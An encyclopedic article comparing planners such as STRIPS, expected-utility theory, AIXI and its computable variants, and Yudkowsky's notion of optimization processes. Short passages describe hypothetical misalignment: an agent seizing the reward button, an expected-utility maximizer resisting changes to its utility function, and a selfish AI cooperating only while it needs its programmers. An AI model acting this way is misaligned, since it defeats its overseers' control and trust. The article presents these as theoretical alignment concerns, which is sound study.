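# Expected-utility maximizers, AIXI and planning programs as rival models of the optimizer in AI alignment

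## What is a planner, and what is an expected-utility maximizer?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Much of the field's writing about risk concerns *optimizers*, systems that steer toward outcomes that rank high by some standard, whether or not anyone wanted that standard. The concept draws on two older models of goal-directed behavior. In the planner model, which comes from the AI laboratories of the 1950s to 1970s, an agent is a program that searches through candidate plans for one that meets a stored goal. The utility model comes from economics, statistics and philosophy, and defines an agent as anything whose choices maximize expected utility, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Its idealized form in AI is AIXI, an uncomputable agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus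 Hutter.

Both models often fit the same system, so they are easy to confuse, but they suggest different internal workings.

### The planning program

Later planning programs followed the pattern of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described in a conference paper printed in *Computers and Automation* (1959). GPS worked on any problem that a user could state as objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions, the operators are legal moves, and the problem is to get from the current position to one where the opponent is in checkmate. In logic, the operators are rules of inference, and the problem is to get from axioms to a theorem.

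GPS chose its operators by *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current object with the goal object, found a difference, and picked an operator known to reduce that difference. If it could not yet apply the operator, making it applicable became a new and ideally easier goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which the parent can reduce by driving. But the car needs a new battery, so the parent has to telephone a repair shop that has one.

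A decade later, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built a planner with the same design for Shakey, a robot cart that pushed boxes between rooms. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that takes three inputs: a start state (a set of logical statements about the world), a set of operators, and a goal statement. Each operator has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can use it, and two lists of effects: statements to delete from the description of the world and statements to add. The program treats all other statements as unchanged.

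| Operator | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(m, n): go from m to n | robot at m | robot at m | robot at n |
| push(k, m, n): push object k from m to n | robot at m, k at m | robot at m, k at m | robot at n, k at n |

Suppose the robot is at *a*, a box is at *b*, and the goal is "box at *c*".

1. STRIPS runs its goal test. A theorem prover tries to derive "box at *c*" from the start state and fails.
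2. The program looks for an operator that would add the missing statement and finds push(box, m, *c*). The precondition, robot and box both at m, becomes a subgoal.
3. The box is at *b*, so m has to be *b*, but the robot is elsewhere. The operator goto(m, *b*) would add "robot at *b*", and its own precondition already holds if m is *a*.
4. STRIPS applies goto(*a*, *b*) to its description of the world, which now reads "robot at *b*, box at *b*".
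5. The precondition of push(box, *b*, *c*) now holds. Applying it gives "robot at *c*, box at *c*".
6. The goal test succeeds, and the plan is goto(*a*, *b*), then push(box, *b*, *c*).

During planning, the operators change only the description of the world. Separate routines drive the robot's motors once the plan is complete. In a harder problem, several operators are relevant at each step, so the search branches into a tree. Trying every applicable operator would make the tree too large, so Fikes and Nilsson borrowed means-ends analysis from GPS. They also gave the program an evaluation function to choose which branch to extend next, based on factors such as the number of goals still open.

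In this program, the goal is a formula in memory, and if a user replaces it, the same search produces a plan for the new goal. The search is a loop visible in the code. The program's designers did not think that all competent behavior had to work this way. Nilsson and Fikes granted in *STRIPS* (1970), a technical note written before the program was finished, that many problems need no search because a specialized program can solve them directly. They thought of such programs as operators that a planner could chain together to solve harder problems.

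*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the "classical planning problem" as one in which the world changes only when a single agent acts on it. But after the robot Shakey carried out a step, the state it was in often differed from the one the planner had predicted. The team added a monitor that checked after each step whether the rest of the plan could still succeed, and requested a new plan if it could not. The planner itself was too simple to represent an action that works nine times in ten, or to compare a safe, modest result with a risky, better one.

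### Expected utility

Expected utility handles such comparisons. Let P(s) be the probability of each possible state of the world s, and let u(a, s) be a number for how good the outcome is if one takes action a and the state is s. Then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

and the rule is to take an action for which this sum is largest. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat, which may or may not be seaworthy, or to stay in their home town. With numbers added for illustration, and an 80 percent chance that the boat is sound, the decision looks like this.

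| | Boat seaworthy (0.8) | Boat not seaworthy (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The boat has the higher expected utility. If the chance that it is sound drops to 50 percent, its expected utility falls to 5 and staying at home becomes the better choice. The two options are equal at 60 percent.

It is fair to ask where the 10, the 6 and the 0 come from. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from preferences. They considered an agent that ranks *lotteries*, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions on the ranking:

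- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

They proved that whenever a ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. In the boat example, suppose the best outcome has utility 10 and the worst has 0. Home then has utility 6 if the agent is indifferent between staying there and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst. The scale is arbitrary, so using 100 and 0 instead would give home a utility of 60 and describe the same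 choices.

Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by considering an agent that is given no probabilities and ranks actions whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. He proved that if the ranking meets a longer list of conditions, it determines a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome, such that the agent ranks actions by expected utility. Philosophers use results of this kind to defend the norm that rational choices maximize expected utility. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, these results supply the most compelling arguments for the norm because they derive it from modest-looking conditions on preference.

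Both theorems derive a set of numbers from a pattern of preferences. Neither assumes anything about how the agent arrives at its preferences, and neither implies that the numbers exist anywhere inside the agent. The entry *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com says that expected utility theory offers no decision procedure, only "a way of assessing the results of such procedures". In the boat example, a person who follows the rule "move aboard only if the odds are better than three in five" makes every choice that the formula recommends without multiplying anything.

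How well the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's theorem describe the agent itself is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that they need not be the agent's real beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might fit its psychology better. The same note still leans toward treating them as a discovery about the agent, because this best explains why its preferences fit together. That inference is reasonable for a person, who plainly has beliefs and desires of some kind, but weaker for a machine whose workings are unknown. The theorems also don't establish whether a capable machine's preferences would meet their conditions.

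### Two levels of description

A planner is a procedure with a goal inside it, while expected utility is a standard for judging choices, whatever produces them. Allen Newell, who helped write GPS, later developed a vocabulary that fits this difference in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including electrical circuits, logic gates and a program that manipulates symbols. Each level has its own terms and laws, and each can be built out of the one below. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level, which describes a system only by its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it. At this level, one predicts the system's behavior by a single law, the principle of rationality, under which an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. The principle links knowledge and goals to action "without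 specification of any mechanism". People often predict each other this way without a theory of the brain, as when they guess that a friend who knows about cars will manage to fix one.

STRIPS can be described at both levels. At the knowledge level, we say it has the goal of a box at *c* and knows what pushing does, so we expect a plan that ends with a push to *c*. At the symbol level, it has a goal formula, a theorem prover and a tree of world descriptions. A second program that looks up ready-made plans in a long table could have the same knowledge-level description on every problem in the table, even though it does no search. The utility picture fits both programs equally well because it is a knowledge-level claim about their choices, whereas the planner picture is a claim about the symbol level and would be false of the second program.

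Newell's principle, however, has no notion of a *best* action. If two actions both lead to the goal, both are acceptable, and if two goals conflict, the principle may give no prediction. His example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and her rival behind the other. A full account of what she knows does not determine which door she chooses. Newell allowed that the principle could be extended with expected-value calculations to deal with risk. But in a footnote he complained that theories which credit an agent with a complete set of preferences, covering every choice in every situation, give up on explaining its actions by what it knows about its task, since the preferences already specify the action. The complaint is serious because a utility function fitted to a system's choices after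 the fact may do little more than list those choices again.

### Where the two pictures meet

Nothing prevents a programmer from making expected utility the thing that a planner searches for. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, survey programs of this kind, which look for courses of action with high expected utility instead of plans that are certain to reach a goal. Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. When it tries to move, it might succeed 90 percent of the time and stay where it is the other 10 percent. A fixed list of steps is a poor answer to a problem like that, so the planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that says what to do in each situation. The score of a policy π is

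EV(π) = Σₕ V(h) × Pr(h | π)

where h runs over the possible histories of the robot and its office, V(h) is the value of a history, and Pr(h | π) is the probability of that history if the robot follows π. Suppose the robot earns 10 at each stage when no mail is waiting or in its hands, and pays 1 for every action except staying put. In one six-stage history the robot waits, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, moves twice and delivers it. That history has two rewards and four costs, for a value of 16. The planner's task is to find a policy whose average over all such histories is high. Stating the task is easier than doing it, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Even this toy office has 400 states, and every further yes-or-no feature doubles the figure.

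Such a program is both a planner and an expected-utility maximizer, because it searches and the objective of its search is expected utility. Boutilier and colleagues obtain classical planning as a special case by assuming that every action's result is certain and that only reaching the goal has value. If reaching the goal has a utility of 1 and everything else 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. The two-step plan for the box therefore scores 1, the maximum. So STRIPS also maximizes expected utility, with a very crude utility function, provided that its description of the world is correct.

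In all these programs, people wrote the search and supplied the goal or the values, whereas a neural network is produced by training. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have many billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic, the training data and a score for the network's outputs, such as a measure of error, and they start the weights at random values. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the error, moves them all a small step, and repeats this on fresh data many times. The error measure is part of the training code, and the finished network can run without it. Nobody writes a goal or a search procedure into the weights. Training might still produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which alignment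 researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Anyone can find the search and the goal in STRIPS by reading its source code, but no one can check for a mesa-optimizer that way.

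## What does AIXI compute, and does it plan?

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideally intelligent agent, one that could learn to do well in any world a computer could simulate. AIXI has no source code, but a single equation defines it completely, so we can inspect its goal and how it chooses actions just as fully as we can with STRIPS.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept, made up of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. Reward can be rare. A chess player might get 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles, starting with no knowledge of the environment.

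### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right-hand end.

1. The letter q stands for a program, and each program is a hypothesis about the environment. U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Given q and a list of actions, it prints the percepts that would follow if q were the true environment. The last sum covers only those programs whose output matches everything AIXI has perceived so far, plus one imagined future.
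2. Each matching program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. Added up, the weights give the relative probability of that imagined future.
3. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future.
4. The sum over oₘrₘ averages over the possible last percepts, and the maximum over aₘ selects the last action with the best average. The same pair of steps repeats for the cycle before, and so on back to the present, where AIXI takes the action with the highest resulting value.

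The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. If a universal computer is fed random bits from coin flips, the flips spell out any given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The summed weights of the programs that fit the data are therefore the probability that the machine's output begins with that data. Short programs dominate the sum, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) presents Solomonoff's central result that if a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process, plus a constant. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 350 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs. AIXI needs no separate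 learning procedure, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum.

### A worked example

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, a 10-bit program A and an 11-bit program B. A has twice the weight of B, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The agent can take action L or R. L gives a reward of 1 in both environments, while R gives 0 in A and 2 in B.

With one cycle left, L is worth 1 and R is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so AIXI takes L. With three cycles left, the comparison changes because the payment for R reveals which program is the real environment.

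| First action | Total if A is real (2/3) | Total if B is real (1/3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L twice | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| R, then the better action twice | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 10/3 |

Starting with L and trying R in the second cycle also comes to 3, so R is the best first action. AIXI has no rule for exploring. It gives up a third of a point now because the equation includes the value of the better choices it can make later.

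If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, its best choice would be L, L, L, because each R lowers the expected total by a third. Trying R is worthwhile only if later actions can depend on what the agent sees, which is why the equation alternates maximizations with averages instead of choosing all the actions at once.

The same example shows how much AIXI depends on its initial weights. If B were 12 bits long, its probability would be 1/5 and R would be worth 2.8 as a first action, so AIXI would play L three times and never find out whether B was real. The limitation is general, according to a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that Kim and Lee cite in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). It shows that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, is certain to end up close to optimal in every environment. Hutter did prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI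 in every environment and better in some. That guarantee is weak, because an agent with built-in knowledge of the real world could still do far better there.

### One agent, two formulas

Hutter also gives a second formula, which yields the same actions. Let p be a policy and let V(p, q) be the total future reward that p collects if program q is the environment. Among the programs and policies that fit the history, AIXI follows the policy for which

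Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

is largest. This is the expected-utility formula from the boat example, with policies in place of actions, programs in place of states of the world, and total reward as the utility. It contains no tree and no order of steps. The one-line equation, on the other hand, spells out a tree of every possible plan, which branches in turn over actions and percepts, and passes values back from the tips to the root. Computer scientists call this an expectimax tree. Hutter wrote in 2007 that the alternating series "may be interpreted as abstract planning", and by 2012 he was saying outright that AIXI plans "via a deep expectimax tree search".

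AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer by definition, and its equation has the form of a planner. Calling it a planner needs more care than calling STRIPS one, because a computer can carry out STRIPS's search. Nobody can run AIXI, and the tree in its equation only specifies an action. In Newell's terms, the equation is a knowledge-level description, and other procedures might produce the same choices, or nearly the same, without building the tree.

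### Versions that a computer can run

AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could ever tell whether it had settled.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. It considers every program of up to l bits that, in each cycle, outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward within t steps of computation. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs whose estimates it can prove are never too high. It discards the rest, even those that act well. In each cycle it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good, measured by provable estimates, as any program within the same limits. It needs on the order of t·2^l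 steps per cycle, and 2^l is about 10^30 for 100-bit programs. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer.

AIXItl searches through programs and proofs rather than plans. The program it copies may be a planner, a lookup table or any other program of at most l bits.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) stayed closer to the original equation. With two actions and three possible percepts, as in the example above, the tree has 216 branches over three cycles and about 3.7 million billion over twenty, so the agent samples the tree instead of evaluating every branch. The agent simulates possible futures, concentrating on actions that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. It replaces the set of all programs with a data-compression method that predicts the next bits of the history from the preceding ones, averaging over many models with short memories.

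Hutter lists the tasks that this agent learned: two mazes, a puzzle about a hidden tiger, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker, and Pac-Man. It learned by trial and error, without being given the rules, in up to about a million cycles. These are small problems by today's standards, but at the time the results countered the complaint that AIXI was only a theory by showing that a program of practical size could retain its planning.

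### Predicting oneself instead of planning

AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle, without reusing earlier planning. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of that effort by training a network to predict the moves that their search selects. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with an agent called Self-AIXI, which relies on prediction alone.

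Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted collection of environments and adds a weighted collection of policies, which it updates using the record of its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and afterwards behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI therefore maximizes only at the present step, whereas AIXI's equation also has a maximization at every future step. By the agent's own estimate, each action it chooses is at least as good as what it predicted it would do. The chosen action is added to the record, so later predictions start from improved behavior.

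How well Self-AIXI chooses depends on how accurately it predicts its own actions. Suppose that, in the three-cycle example, it predicts that it will play L in all later cycles, except that after discovering B it will play R with probability p each time. Playing L first is worth 3. Playing R first is worth 8/3 + 2p/3, which is higher only if p is more than a half. At p = 1 the value is 10/3, the same as in AIXI's tree. An agent that wrongly expects to make too little use of the discovery will play L first, and so never get the evidence that would correct its expectation.

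Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's over time under two conditions. First, the collection of policies has to include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is awkward because that policy depends on the collection. Second, the agent has to be "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that its shortfall from the optimum is not much larger after actions it would not have chosen than after actions it would. They conjectured that the second condition holds outside exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

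Kim and Lee regard the assumptions in that proof as unjustified and repair it by having the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The agent then has some chance of taking any path, so if its predictions become accurate along the path it actually takes, they also become accurate for paths it usually avoids. This guarantees only that the agent ends up within a small margin of the optimum. They still need the first condition, in a form known as a *grain of truth*, which requires the agent's hypotheses to include the truth about a world in which the agent itself is acting. One known way to meet it is to give the agent a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

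*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as "entirely replacing planning" and as a possible model of how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

Kim and Lee go further with their own agent, AIQI, which drops the environment model as well. It uses the history and a candidate action to predict directly how much reward it will receive over the next several cycles. If it occasionally acts at random and the grain-of-truth assumption holds, it too eventually becomes close to optimal.

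| Agent | Predicts percepts | Chooses among future actions | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | yes | yes, over all plans | no |
| AIXItl | depends on the program it copies | depends on the program it copies | in principle, at a cost of t·2^l |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | yes | yes, over sampled plans | yes |
| Self-AIXI | yes | no | only in approximation |
| AIQI | no | no | only in approximation |

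Self-AIXI and AIQI score the actions available now and take the best one, so they search one step ahead instead of searching through plans. This barely reduces their expected reward in the long run. Near-optimal behavior is therefore not evidence of planning, at least for idealized agents.

However, their different internal workings can lead AIXI and AIQI to behave differently when they learn from a history that another policy produced. AIXI will still become optimal whenever any agent could. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI may not, because it can end up choosing the actions that led to the most reward when followed by the other policy's later actions.

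### Where the goal comes from

In STRIPS the goal is a formula such as "box at *c*". AIXI's equation instead contains a sum of rewards, which are numbers the agent receives from outside, so whoever controls them decides what the agent works toward. Hutter intended this, since he expected people to play the part of the environment and to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". To get a box moved, a supervisor has to give reward when the box moves, and AIXI has to work out from the history what earns the reward. "Reward comes when the box is at *c*" and "reward comes when the supervisor presses a button" may fit the history equally well, which is one reason people worry that such an agent would seize the button.

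Several theorists have therefore replaced the reward sum with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. Hibbard treats AIXI as the special case in which a history's utility is the reward received. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents value surprise instead, so they treat exploration as an end in itself. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked out the mathematics for a wide class of utility functions and found two complications.

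An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, but never pressing it is worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision.

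Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can filter them all out. When utility is a sum of rewards, the sum ends there, as if the agent had died. A more general utility function needs a value for a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to treat the break as death, and suggest that it could instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst.

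Whether the end of an interaction is treated as death or as ignorance can change which action is best. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first step, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the interaction ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because rewards in this environment are never below 1, so even the worst possible continuation gives 1 per step.

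A utility function of this kind gives the agent a goal without a supervisor giving it rewards. But the function still depends only on what the agent does and perceives, so two situations that produce the same camera images for the whole of the agent's life have the same utility, whether or not there is a box at *c*.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computers that exchange messages, each with a memory the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can therefore alter AIXI's computation, slow it down or switch it off. A robot lacks this protection. Hutter gives the example of a robot that may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the mistake. He concluded that such a robot would need some survival skills built in.

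AIXI also can't represent itself exactly as part of the world. Its hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains it. For the same reason, it can't exactly represent a second AIXI. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) named the general problem, which is that real agents are parts of the world they reason about.

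Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rebuild the theory around agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe that includes the agent. Like Self-AIXI, such an agent predicts both its own actions and its percepts, but it uses a single model for both, so evidence about itself can also be evidence about the rest of the world. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth. The agent can choose its actions either by planning or by learning a policy from its predictions, so putting it inside the world does not determine whether it plans.

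It can, however, change which action is best. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world finds that defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent in the framework of Meulemans and colleagues takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Both agents maximize expected reward, but they differ on whether the probabilities in the formula may depend on the agent's own action when that action has no causal influence on the other player.

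## Which picture lay behind early talk of "optimization processes"?

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), began to describe powerful AI systems as "optimization processes". The expected-utility picture shaped his meaning more than the planning-program picture did, but he named neither as the term's origin. He said he got the idea by comparing human intelligence with natural selection and with a device from a science fiction story.

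An author's own account is the most direct evidence of where an idea came from, though authors can misremember. Citations are also good evidence, as are definitions that reuse an older theory's terms. Examples are weaker evidence, since a writer may mention chess only because readers know the game.

### Three cases

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he arrived at the idea of an optimization process, though he warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the years. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because people can try out an action in their heads, while natural selection has to play everything out in reality. He then began a story about a physical effect that forced the future into a small set of outcomes but was neither intelligent nor a form of evolution.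 Now that he had three cases instead of two, he looked for what they had in common and called it an optimization process, "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

Yudkowsky complained that he had missed the danger in his own 1997 AI design for six years, which dates the insight to about 2003. The term "optimization process" was in print by May 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a safe superintelligence should aim at, says that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for such a system than "artificial intelligence". The LessWrong wiki's entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process* explains that "artificial intelligence" can make people imagine something humanlike, while a system could change the world drastically without being humanlike or conscious.

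Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) calls the fictional device an Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, because time resets whenever it lands tails. The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. With a 99 percent chance of a reset after heads and a 1 percent chance after tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times as often as heads.

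In the essay, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He sets the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building, a great success by that standard. A human rescuer would never have considered blowing up the building, but the pump has no step at which it could rule this out, because it doesn't consider options at all.

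The Outcome Pump has an explicit objective, its reset probabilities, but no plans and no model of the world. It also does not strictly maximize anything. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine pays out money, and the chance of a reset is 99.999999 percent if it pays $10 and 99.99999 percent if it pays $100. These settings multiply the odds of $100 against $10 by ten, so if $10 was a hundred times more likely to begin with, it is still ten times more likely with the pump on.

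Of the three cases, only people plan, and the Outcome Pump is not an expected-utility maximizer. In all three, though, the outcome falls within a small part of what could have happened, and that part ranks high by some standard. Yudkowsky saw this description as a step beyond defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The word "goal" makes people picture an agent that wants things, so they ask whether it might think better of its goals or realize what its programmers really meant, which nobody would ask about an Outcome Pump.

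The utility picture enters the same essay when Yudkowsky turns from the general idea to AI. He imagined a machine that takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions, using a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer the future toward different outcomes. A planner such as STRIPS would fit much of this description, because it also has a model of what its actions do and a goal that a user can replace. But the passage does not mention a search, and its one technical term, "utility function", comes from decision theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* confirms that Yudkowsky had this theory in mind earlier. He recalled already reasoning, at about the age of twenty, that an expected-utility maximizer would not let anyone tamper with its utility function. He knew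 the mathematics but not the standard names, so he made up his own.

### Optimization power

In 2008 Yudkowsky turned the idea into a measure. Take all the possible outcomes, and count those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least as good, the optimization power in bits is

log₂(N / n)

Suppose a control panel has ten on-off switches, and only one of the 1,024 settings starts the machine. Someone who starts it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If four of the settings would work, the figure is 8 bits. Twenty bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million. When outcomes vary continuously, a measure of each region's size replaces the count.

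Optimization power is the same whether a program tried every setting, worked out the right one or read it off a card, because the formula uses only the outcome, the ranking and the range of possibilities. In Newell's terms, it is a knowledge-level measure.

The measure needs a ranking of outcomes, which an observer usually has to guess. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if somebody wanted exactly that sequence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens, even after counting the words needed to state its preferences and power, and if there is no simpler mechanical account. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, saying that it wants to adds nothing. His companion essay *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that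 beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is far easier for an opponent to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. With a billiard shot, by contrast, one normally has to work through the collisions to know where the balls will stop.

By this test, whether something is an optimizer depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the concept to predict people, because it could model their brains as machinery. The 2008 concept is therefore a poor guide to what is inside a system, and he did not present it as one.

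Yudkowsky's measure of optimization uses only part of expected utility theory. Ranking outcomes requires just the first two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, completeness and transitivity. Yudkowsky explicitly kept transitivity. In biology, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and he declined to call such a cycle optimization. A utility function is needed only when outcomes are uncertain. An observer then combines it with probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each possible plan, and counts how many plans score at least as high as the chosen one. If 16 plans out of 1,024 do, the chosen plan represents 6 bits of optimization. The probabilities are the observer's own, so an observer who knows less than the agent will tend to underestimate it.

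His vocabulary often came from planning. *Optimization* compares the number of legal chess moves with the number of winning ones. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) describes a mind's power as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space, which may consist of possible futures (planning) or possible designs (invention). But the "search space" in these passages is part of the observer's calculation. The system itself need not search it, as in the case of the person who reads the switch settings off a card.

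Readers of the two essays raised several objections. One reader asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also helps people get unlikely things they want. Another pointed out that if the time and resources used do not count, the best method is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's reply to both was his definition of intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. Under this definition, a system's intelligence depends on the time and resources it uses to achieve its results as well as on how improbable they are.

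Another objection was to his statement that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. Suppose any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that there is no optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the event is with an optimizer and without one, and the number of bits gives only the probability of doing at least this well by chance.

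Programmers had recently produced a provably perfect checkers player, and readers argued about whether such a program optimizes when it plays or whether all the optimizing happened when people worked out the solution. Yudkowsky's essay raises a similar puzzle about Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which has to find new good moves in each game. The measure gives the same number of bits whichever answer is right.

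### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky pictured a machine with percepts coming in, actions going out, and a model and a utility function between them, which looks much like AIXI. The dates would allow Hutter to have influenced him. Hutter presented his "rational decision maker" to an email discussion group in April 2002, in a message that Wei Dai (2002) quoted in his reply, and by 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing about AIXI on another list. But Yudkowsky's account of the insight does not mention AIXI, and a shared background could also explain the resemblance. One message in Hutter's *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, for instance, treats a family of definitions of intelligence, including its author's own, as the maximization of some quantity by a system interacting with its environment.

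Yudkowsky used AIXI mainly to test other people's proposals. His opponent in the 2003 debate was Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel doubted that anyone yet knew enough to produce a systematic theory of AI morality, or to tell whether one was necessary, and he expected to learn more by experimenting. Yudkowsky thought that experiments could go well until it was too late, because a completely selfish AI would cooperate with its programmers only as long as it needed them, and they would take its cooperation as proof that their methods worked.

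When Yudkowsky described such failures, the designers tended to answer that their finished system would have some feature to prevent them. Nobody could say this about AIXI, because its definition is complete, so he called it an "acid test" of intuitions. If a designer's approach sounded safe when applied to AIXI, Yudkowsky could show from the equation where it would go wrong. He added that people who really knew how to program some behavior should be able to see whether AIXI would have it.

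Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his team would notice in a system they knew well. This is partly persuasive, because a mistake about AIXI shows that an intuition is unreliable but not that a system with a different design would lead to the same disaster.

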